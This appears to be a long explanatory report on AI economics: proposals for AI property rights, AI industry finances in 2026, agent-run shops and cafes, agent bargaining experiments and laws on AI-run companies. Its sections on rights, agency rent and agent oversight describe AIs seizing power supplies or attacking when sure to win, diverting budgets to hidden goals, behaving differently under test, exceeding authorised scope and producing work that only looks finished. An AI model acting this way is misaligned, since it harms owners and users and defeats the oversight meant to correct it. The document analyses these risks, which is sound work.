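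Their example is an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and hires people to look after its servers. Suppose a repair takes one hour of computing if the AI steers a robot, or five hours of a person's time. If the AI could otherwise use that hour of computing for something worth 50 dollars, it will pay a person up to 50 dollars for the repair, or 10 dollars an hour. If computing is so plentiful that the hour is worth only 2 dollars, it will pay at most 40 cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage but cannot live on the wage. So the abundant computing that makes AI cheap for customers would also lower the pay of people who compete with AI.

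It also matters which resource is scarce. People do not need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could buy them with food or energy it can spare. But an AI short of energy would compete with people for it, and Salib and Goldstein admit that it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply. They hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage, perhaps by making nuclear fusion work. That might happen, but an AI with an endless goal, such as finding prime numbers, could soon want the new energy too.

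### Bargaining with someone stronger

To show why even rivals may prefer peace, Salib and Goldstein imagine people and AIs in a dispute over resources. War would destroy 20% of the resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so war is worth an average of 40% of the original resources to each side. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%, war is worth 72% to them and 8% to people. Both sides still prefer some peaceful divisions to war, but people may have to accept little more than 8%. As the AIs' chance of winning approaches 100%, the minimum share that people would accept falls towards zero.

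One of Barnett's critics calls this kind of bargain extortion. Barnett replies that AIs would create so much wealth that people could still expect a comfortable retirement. The critic also doubts that owning property would keep an AI honest, since it could trade on most days and commit a crime whenever that was more profitable. Suppose an AI has 100 units of wealth and could double them through a crime, with a 40% chance of losing everything. The crime would leave it with 120 units on average, so an AI that cared only about its average wealth would commit it. Barnett answers that laws and institutions already get people with very different goals to cooperate. The critic thinks this works largely because most people never seriously consider theft or murder, whereas an AI might. If so, the police would have to catch far more offenders among AIs than among humans.

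Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties along with these rights. An AI might lose money, or its permission to trade, if it bought weapons or political influence, or if it improved itself without human oversight. Since a breach might do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much it helped the AI escape human control. People could also make sure that AIs would still lose a lot in a war with humans. An off switch would help even if it worked only some of the time, and so would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people.

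They argue that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win a war against people with almost no losses, and would add little danger in the case of one too weak to threaten people. Rights matter for the systems in between. They concede that rights might lead an AI to trade peacefully for years and attack once it is sure to win, when it would otherwise have attacked early and perhaps lost. They judge that the benefits outweigh this risk, but that judgement depends heavily on the first table, in which war without rights is practically certain. If companies could keep such AIs under control until they had built safer ones, granting rights would give up some of that control for a much smaller benefit.

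### An AI that wants nothing for itself

If developers could train an AI that had no goals of its own and only wanted to help its users, it would work hard without pay, and offering it money would not make it more cooperative. Barnett's point about loyal AIs applies here, since such a system could hand over whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that nobody knows how to produce an AI like this reliably, and that existing models already resist attempts to change their goals. Pay is then insurance against failed training, but it works only if the AI wants something that money or computing can buy. Barnett accepts that property rights would not restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake.

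Even if everyone stood to gain from AI systems owning property, it might not happen without a decision to allow it. Salib and Goldstein point out that judges are unlikely to ignore written law to enforce an AI's contract, and that companies are unlikely to open bank accounts for their obsolete models. Legislatures would have to act first, but some American states have instead denied AI legal personhood.

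## Who is collecting the money in 2026

Company accounts show that chipmakers have made most of the profit from AI so far, while the two best-known developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, still lose money. Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Annual figures in an American share prospectus must pass an independent audit, but quarterly figures normally have no full audit. Most figures for OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, come from journalists' unnamed sources.

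### Chips, data centres and power

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres. In the next quarter, to 25 October, revenue rose to $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year before, with $107.6 billion from data centres, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Nvidia's net profit that quarter was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. This was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which was about $27 billion in roughly the same three months.

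Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies paid $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses paid the remaining $47.5 billion. Part of the profit has already gone to Nvidia's shareholders, because the company spent $28.1 billion in the quarter on dividends and share buybacks. More money will go to its suppliers, as its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. The recent part of that rise came from long contracts for memory chips.

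The cloud companies are investing on a similar scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported earlier in the year. The $725 billion is planned spending, not income.

Nvidia records the whole sale of a chip at once, while the cloud company that buys it spreads the cost over the chip's life. If chips last five years, the $60.1 billion of equipment from last quarter will add about $12 billion a year to the cloud companies' recorded costs. Adding up everyone's profits for 2026 therefore makes the industry look more profitable than it is.

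Some of the money now comes from outside investors. Meta hoped to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). By late October, doubts about whether the spending would pay off had driven down AI shares worldwide.

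Power companies collect money too, and some of it may come from people who use no AI. Marciniak cites a 2024 study for the state of Virginia, which found that data centres were paying the full cost of their electricity supply. But the study estimated that new power stations and lines, together with higher energy prices, could add roughly $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs.

### Revenue and losses at Anthropic and OpenAI

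Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to almost $4.6 billion in 2025. Its operating loss, which is its loss before financing costs and tax, grew from $3 billion to $8.1 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reported these audited annual figures from the prospectus.

Anthropic's sales nearly caught up with its costs in the first nine months of 2026, when it lost a little under 4 cents for each dollar that customers paid. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when revenue was $17 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

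Computing and infrastructure were Anthropic's largest cost, at $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, or 55 cents of each dollar of revenue. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's commitments to suppliers at $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $67.8 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing or draw on its savings just to pay those bills.

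Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two of them provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and that many large clients have no long-term contract. Suppliers therefore have a firmer claim on Anthropic's future income than shareholders do, and shareholders bear more of the risk that customers leave.

Anthropic's much larger headline net loss, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, included a $72.4 billion accounting charge that used no cash. The charge came mainly from notes that investors can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 million and the shares due in exchange come to be worth $3 million, the company records a $2 million loss although it has paid nothing. The investor gains $2 million at the expense of the other shareholders, who will own less of the company than if it had sold those shares at the later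 price.

OpenAI loses much more on smaller sales. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. That loss excludes another $2.6 billion that the company paid its staff in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. With that included, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for each dollar it received. The adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third.

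Reports of OpenAI's more recent sales conflict. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a yearly rate of about $50 billion, unchanged in two months, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion in September. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better. At a yearly rate of $70 billion, OpenAI would have taken in $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than it earned in two average months of the previous quarter. The higher figure may count something other than money already earned, such as signed contracts.

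Microsoft receives money from OpenAI whether or not OpenAI makes a profit. OpenAI pays it 20% of revenue until the payments total $38 billion, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. If the 20% applies to all revenue, Microsoft earned about $2 billion from a quarter in which OpenAI lost several times that amount.

### Who holds the shares

An AI developer's owners can gain even if the company makes no profit, as long as other investors will pay more for their shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. It sold shares to the public at $83 in November, and they closed the first day of trading at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's valuation reached $1.25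 trillion the same month, up from $852 billion in March but below the $1.4 trillion it had sought, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources. OpenAI's finance chief later confirmed the valuation.

Nobody has received these trillions, because a valuation is the price of the few shares that changed hands multiplied by the total number of shares. Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so for now its shareholders can get cash only by selling their shares to someone else.

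Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion that buyers paid in its public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares and kept nearly 240 million, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported. Each therefore received about $280 million in cash and still held shares worth nearly $20 billion.

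The table uses the offer price of $83 and counts only existing shares, which were worth about $1.1 trillion. The higher valuations also count shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with options.

| Holder | Approximate value | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $160 billion | None |
| Google | $150 billion | None |
| The seven founders | $139 billion | One per share, plus the special founders' share |
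| Buyers in the public offering | $81 billion | One per share |
| Employees, funds and others | $570 billion | Some shares carry votes, some do not |

The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The founders own about an eighth of these shares. Their special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each founder's holding adds 1.6%, so together they have about 61% of those votes. Trammell and Ho mention other possible structures, including one that would let minority shareholders veto certain changes in company policy.

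Several of Anthropic's shareholders also sell it computing power or computer parts. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic will return some of that money to them when it pays for chips and data centres. Their sales figures therefore overstate how much users are paying for AI.

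Private funds did far better than the public. Menlo Ventures put in about $1 billion from 2023 onwards and held a stake that press reports valued at $14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Singapore's state investment fund, GIC, invested more than $4.5 billion, so a government will share in any gain. Members of the public who bought at the first trade paid $111.50 a share and were down 13% by the end of the day. The listing made thousands of employees millionaires, Gulf News reported, though most existing shareholders must wait up to six months to sell, and the founders up to a year.

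Ownership of OpenAI is less clear. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, according to Dr. Web's *Verbrennt OpenAI 2026 mehr Geld als jedes Unternehmen zuvor?* (2026). Employees' shares and a pool reserved for future grants made up about another 26%, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Earmarks $50B for Employee Stock Grant* (2026), which cited a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify. Later investors have diluted all these stakes. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, which would have given the new investors about 14% and reduced a 27% stake to 23%, unless its holder bought more.

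The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and had a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Little of this wealth had yet reached anyone outside the company, though a charity can't easily spend wealth that is mostly shares in one unlisted company.

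Anthropic has a smaller plan of this kind, under which 5% of its shares will go to a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu. OpenAI proposed giving the US government 5% of the company in an arrangement that would include other leading developers, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). At the March valuation, OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

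### What business customers have gained

In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey the consultancy McKinsey published in August, 37% of firms reported some effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier. But the share of large firms expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%. Kahawatungu's figures from the prospectus imply that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much with it in September 2026 as a year earlier.

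The survey counts firms that see an effect, so it would miss gains that grew at firms already counted. AI may also be costing many firms as much as it saves them. Or the gains may have gone to the firms' customers. If ten rival insurers each cut their costs by $5 a policy and competition forces them to cut prices by the same amount, none of them reports higher earnings, and the policyholders get the whole saving. A flat earnings figure is therefore consistent both with AI being useless to business and with the public gaining most from it.

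Output can be measured more directly in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September. A company that charges for AI by the amount of text it produces earns more from the extra code, whether or not anyone uses the program. However, the extra work may have improved existing software or gone into firms' internal tools, which would not show up as releases or downloads.

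Most American firms don't yet use AI. The share telling the Census Bureau that they do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August. Big companies may also be getting most of the early gains. Marciniak cites research by Babina and colleagues, who found that US firms investing more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, but that the gains were concentrated among larger firms.

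### What has happened to workers

In an experiment that Marciniak describes, 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and assessors rated their work 18% better. The weaker writers improved most. As with the customer-support workers, however, the employer may keep the gain.

The clearest sign of harm is among people at the start of their careers. In their August 2026 update of a Stanford study often called "Canaries", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job loss, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates.

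Both findings can be true. Suppose 20 of every 100 graduates would normally enter highly exposed occupations, and a fifth of those openings disappear. Four graduates then need other work. If three find it, graduate unemployment rises by only one percentage point, even though all four have lost the career they wanted and may earn less.

Remote work, rather than AI, may be causing the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are ones people can do from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners if having experienced staff work remotely makes beginners harder to train. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

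A strong record did not protect freelancers from losing work to AI text and image tools, and some of the best suffered disproportionately, according to the study that Marciniak cites. Their clients may have saved money, but freelancers' earnings data cannot show how any savings were divided between the clients and the companies that sold them the tools.

### What the accounts leave undecided

High revenue with heavy losses is consistent with both the view that owners will gain most and the view that users will. If owners gain most, investors are paying now for a position that will earn large profits later. If users gain most, competition is forcing developers to spend everything they earn on better models, and investors are subsidizing users. At OpenAI, investors covered about $1.35 of spending for every dollar that customers paid, but some of the investors' money went to developing future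 models, so not all of it subsidized users.

Nvidia's profits are stronger evidence for the owners' view, because they show that a supplier can keep a large margin while developers compete. But Nvidia's buyers have not yet earned back what they are spending. Marciniak compares this with the American telecommunications boom, when yearly investment by listed companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. Several companies failed, but their cables became part of the later internet. If AI spending collapsed similarly, today's shareholders would have paid for data centres that users later got cheaply. The AI boom would leave less behind, though, because chips lose their value much faster than cables.

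Consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, does not appear in any company's accounts. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that consumers provide half of the company's revenue and that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026). Consumer revenue is therefore about $1.40 a month per weekly user, and more than nine in ten of those users pay nothing. The accounts leave out most of the service's value if it is worth $10 a month to a typical user, but almost none if it is worth $1.

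Legally, none of the income in these accounts belongs to an AI. Even the money Anthropic spent on keeping Claude running is Anthropic's expense and its suppliers' revenue.

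## What AI agents earn, hold and keep from their owners

A few AI agents now run small businesses with budgets and customers, and others have cryptocurrency wallets. These are the closest AI systems have come to having their own money, but most of the businesses have lost money, and whatever is left belongs to people or companies.

### Shops run by agents

In 2025 Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment it called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, acted as wholesaler and restocked the shop.

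Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. A discount of that size can remove the whole profit, since a snack that costs $3 and normally sells for $4 earns nothing at 25% off. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

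The second phase used newer models and better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The company charted the profits without giving a total, but they cannot have been large. Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines by August 2025, and their combined sales had reached just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

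One of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive, but this helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

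People could step in at any time. Claudius could not pay for goods itself, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. When staff convinced it that one of them had been elected chief executive, the project's overseers took the post back. The shop did worse among strangers, and Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

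Andon Labs gave its next agents larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude. Luna did not own the shop, although the shop's website called it the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and was signed "Luna, Owner". The company's two founders signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, and Andon Labs employs the staff, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

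Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It missed that target, and by September it had only $60,000 left and sales far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quoted. If it kept losing about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last another seven and a half months.

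Reports differ on how much Luna controls. It interviewed and hired the shop's workers. In August Luna, which legally owns nothing, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. However, Stan (2026) noted in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. The SFGate reporter thought that people still had to approve every decision. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist, and he sometimes ignored its instructions.

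Andon Labs' tiny café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, arranged permits, electricity and suppliers, and hired the baristas. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink since mid-April, but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on setup.

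That excuse was less convincing by November. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's computing bill matched or exceeded revenue. If nine customers spend $6 each on such a day, the whole $54 goes to the model's supplier, and Andon Labs must pay for coffee beans, rent and wages with other money. The developer of an agent's model can thus earn money even when the agent runs a business at a loss.

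Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, is much more optimistic. He told Lichtenberg that he doubted people could run vending machines much better than an agent, and that in two years agents might be able to run a company like Walmart. He has a business interest in such claims, since Andon Labs has begun offering other firms the software it uses to run its shops. He also admitted that agents do better at running simple businesses. A shop in a good location with few customers may be a poor test of any manager, human or AI.

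Freelance work gives a broader measure of what agents could earn. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video. In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a baseline and a poor guide to today's agents. Even if an agent completed all 240 projects, its operator would receive the fees.

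### Wallets and a chatbot's fortune

Banks open accounts only for people and organisations, but any person or program can create a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever has the wallet's private key, a secret number, can send its coins. If an agent held the only copy of the key, the agent's owner might be unable to spend the coins even if a court ruled that they belonged to the owner.

The key to an agent's wallet is usually stored on a server that somebody else runs. That person can copy the key, move the coins or switch the agent off. An owner who wants more protection can use a wallet that requires two keys for each payment and give the agent only one. So an agent controls the money in its wallet only to the extent that people have given up their own access to it.

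The best-known AI fortune came from speculation. Andy Ayrey, a researcher from New Zealand, built a chatbot called Truth Terminal and connected it to the social network X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin. That October someone else launched a cryptocurrency inspired by the chatbot's jokes, the chatbot promoted it, and people sent some of the coins to its wallet. At their peak, the coins had a total market value of more than $1 billion. The chatbot's wallet held only a small fraction of them, and the price later fell by more than 90%.

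Truth Terminal wrote the posts that made the coin famous, but Ayrey could decide which of them to publish, and he controlled the wallet. He planned for an organisation called the Truth Collective to hold the chatbot's assets until AI systems can own property. For now, the money belongs to the chatbot only in the sense that Ayrey has promised to treat it that way. The arrangement resembles a trust for a child, except that someone can sue on the child's behalf if a trustee spends the money on himself, while the chatbot would have no legal claim if the people in charge spent its coins on something else.

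In May 2026 a claim spread that an AI agent called Manfred had formed its own company. Such claims warrant caution, because even if an agent did all the paperwork, the company would still need a legal person to oversee it, who could overrule the agent or wind the company up.

### What a worker can keep from an employer

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. One employee told an agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in the office on its behalf. The agent was still following an instruction when it bought them. It is harder to say whether an agent could gain something that its owner never meant to give it.

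Human workers often do this, and it is legal. Suppose a firm hires someone to win a contract. The chance of success is 0.6 with ordinary work and 0.9 with real effort, and 10 dollars would just make up for the long hours that real effort takes. The firm can see whether it won the contract but not how hard the worker tried, so it offers a bonus, b, only if it wins. The worker has no savings, so the firm cannot impose a fine.

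The worker will make the effort only if

0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.6b

which means that b must be at least 33.3. A worker who tries hard then receives the bonus nine times in ten, or 30 on average. The effort cost 10, so the worker is 20 better off. A firm that could watch the work would simply have paid 10 for it. The other 20 is the worker's agency rent.

The rent arises because a worker who doesn't try still has a 60% chance of the 33.3 bonus, worth 20 on average, and the firm has to make trying at least as attractive. If a worker who didn't try succeeded only 30% of the time, a bonus of 16.7 would be enough and the rent would fall to 5. Rents are largest in jobs where success is weak evidence of effort.

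Sometimes the bonus needed to induce effort costs the firm more than the effort brings in. If the contract is worth 80, effort adds 24 to its expected value and costs the worker only 10, so both could gain from it. But the firm gets 42 after paying the average bonus, compared with 48 if it offers no bonus and accepts ordinary work. It therefore offers no bonus, and the two lose a combined gain of 14.

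### Why an AI agent might get no rent

None of this necessarily applies to an AI. Its hard work may require only electricity and computing, which the operator pays for and can see on the bill. A developer may also be able to train the agent to try hard without a bonus.

Testing can also help show whether an agent is trying. A firm learns little about a worker from one contract, but an operator can run the same agent on 100 practice contracts and count how many it wins. Few human employees would accept such a test. An agent that tries should win about 90, and one that doesn't should win about 60. The test works only if the agent behaves the same way in practice as on real work, which becomes harder to guarantee as agents get better at telling the two apart.

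If training works perfectly, the rent of 20 goes to the owner, or to customers if competition forces the owner to cut prices. This is one reason to expect AI to raise owners' incomes even when it does the same work as the people it replaces.

But training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, and the score only roughly measures what the owner wants. An agent might learn to produce work that looks finished but isn't, or it might acquire a goal of its own. The owner would not know about that goal, so would not offer a bonus to satisfy it. The agent would then pursue the goal by drawing on its budget instead of its pay.

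Suppose a type of job takes an honest agent between $60 and $100 of computing, depending on its difficulty. An agent that gets an easy one could do it for $60, spend $25 on something else and bill the owner $85, which looks normal. The $25 is also an agency rent, because the agent can take it only while the owner cannot tell easy jobs from hard ones.

An owner with many such bills could detect smaller thefts by averaging them. If the costs of honest jobs are spread evenly over that range, they average $80, and over 10,000 jobs even an extra dollar on each would stand out. But the owner must know what honest jobs cost. If every agent in the trade is a copy of the same model and diverts the same dollar, the average across the trade includes the theft and nothing looks unusual. Seymour Cash's weak supervision of Claudius is a mild example of this problem, since a supervisor built on the same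 model may miss the same mistakes.

Catching the agent might not deter the next one either, because an agent that owns nothing can't lose wages and savings the way a dishonest employee can. The threat of replacement would deter only an agent that cares whether it continues.

In 2026, agents from more than one leading developer exceeded the scope that people had authorised. This is a reason to doubt that training is perfect, but it is not by itself evidence of agency rent, which would require showing that resources went to a purpose other than the owner's. An agent can also break its limits by trying too hard to finish the task its owner set, just as an employee might break a safety rule to meet a deadline.

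An imperfect AI agent can lose its owner a lot of money without keeping any itself. In Project Vend, customers gained from the bad decisions of an agent called Claudius. Anthropic and Andon Labs bore the cost, and their employees got cheap metal cubes. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave so much away because training had made it eager to please.

An AI agent's operator may also profit at the user's expense. Suppose an AI travel agent can book either of two equally good hotels, one at $100 and the other at $110, and the more expensive one pays the operator an $8 commission. If the agent books that hotel, the traveller loses $10 and the operator gains $8. The traveller is unlikely to find out, because people use such agents partly to avoid comparing hotels themselves.

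### Agents that bargain for people

When two people's AI agents bargain with each other, the better agent can win money for its owner from the other side without keeping any itself. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that richer users may have more capable agents and so get better deals, which would add to existing inequality. Most research on bargaining between agents had used imaginary goods, so Anthropic set up a market with real ones.

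For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and made deals over the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know about this difference, and they learned only at the end which run's trades they would actually carry out. In that run, every agent used Opus, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including the purchase of a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

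In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Over all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. Those differences are large given the median price of $12. The table shows two individual sales and the average fairness ratings, on a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides.

| | Opus | Haiku |
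|---|---|---|
| Price it got for the same lab-grown ruby | $65 | $35 |
| Price it got for the same broken bicycle | $65 | $38 |
| Average fairness rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 4.06 |

In the run that counted, the average person made 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales, and the sales came to only about $58. Someone who made all of those deals through Haiku would have been about $14 worse off, before counting any deals that Haiku failed to make.

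People with the weaker model mostly did not notice their disadvantage. Their fairness ratings were almost identical to those of people with the stronger model, and they were about as satisfied with their deals, even though they could see the results of all four runs. In an ordinary market they would have seen only one result, and the seller who got $38 for the bicycle would not have known about the $65 price.

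Anthropic also asked people to rank their four sets of trades. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set. If all 28 had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The result is consistent with people noticing no difference, but 28 people are too few to rule out that some of them did.

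People could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay significantly less either.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder and check the results more carefully. Companies could also learn which kinds of offers agents tend to accept, much as online shops have learned to hold people's attention. It is unclear which of these effects would be larger.

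The rich have an advantage even if anyone can buy the best agent. Suppose the best agent costs $200 a month more than a basic one and saves its user 2% on every purchase. It pays for itself only if the user spends more than $10,000 a month. Someone who spends $100,000 a month gains $1,800 after the extra fee, while someone who spends $2,000 would save only $40 and is better off keeping the basic agent. The second person may then have to negotiate with the first person's better agent when selling a car or renting a flat.

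Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency, so that they all start with equal purchasing power. This could help where agents compete for something scarce, such as computing time or restaurant tables. It would not be enough if the agents differed in skill. In Project Deal, everyone started with $100, but those with Haiku agents still got worse prices.

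Giving everyone a better agent would remove the difference, but some of the benefit would go to developers. Suppose a better agent moves $5 from the other side to its user in each deal and costs $2 more to run. A user who upgrades alone gains $3, and the other side loses $5. If both upgrade, the price returns to where it started and each has paid $2 for nothing. Neither can then go back to the cheaper agent alone without losing another $3. Both sides could still come out ahead if better agents also find trades that weaker ones miss, as the extra deals in Project Deal suggest. For example, one additional deal that leaves each side $4 better off would cover the cost of both upgrades for two deals.

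## Whether the law will let AI systems own property

Most proposals for changing company law would let an AI system run a company that owns property, rather than own property in its own name. This is a smaller change, because a company is already a legal person. Whether people or AI systems would gain depends on who holds the company's shares, who manages it, who pays for any harm and who can shut it down.

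Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment, which some campaigners want courts to treat as persons. These laws stop an AI from owning property, but a human owner can still let an AI manage a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

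Existing law in some US states may already let an AI system control a company that owns property. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues note, but the members of a limited liability company (LLC) can largely write their own rules about who makes decisions. They could agree that the company will follow a program's instructions. Delaware and Wyoming also let people form an LLC without naming its owners. It is less clear whether an LLC run by a program could survive after its last human member left.

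### Argentina's bill

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced the best-known proposal in the Financial Times on 3 June 2026, days after sending a draft law to Congress. Daily Maverick reported that he described a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own and operate, with human shareholders optional.

The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more cautious. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business, share its profits and bear its losses. An AI system is not a person in Argentine law, so it could not be a member of a company. Another company could be a member, but El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that, under existing law, humans are expected to represent any company that takes part in another.

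The bill creates an "automated company", which needs no employees for its ordinary operations. It must have a human administrator, who may leave decisions to AI but must supervise the results, according to CNA. The company pays for any harm its AI causes.

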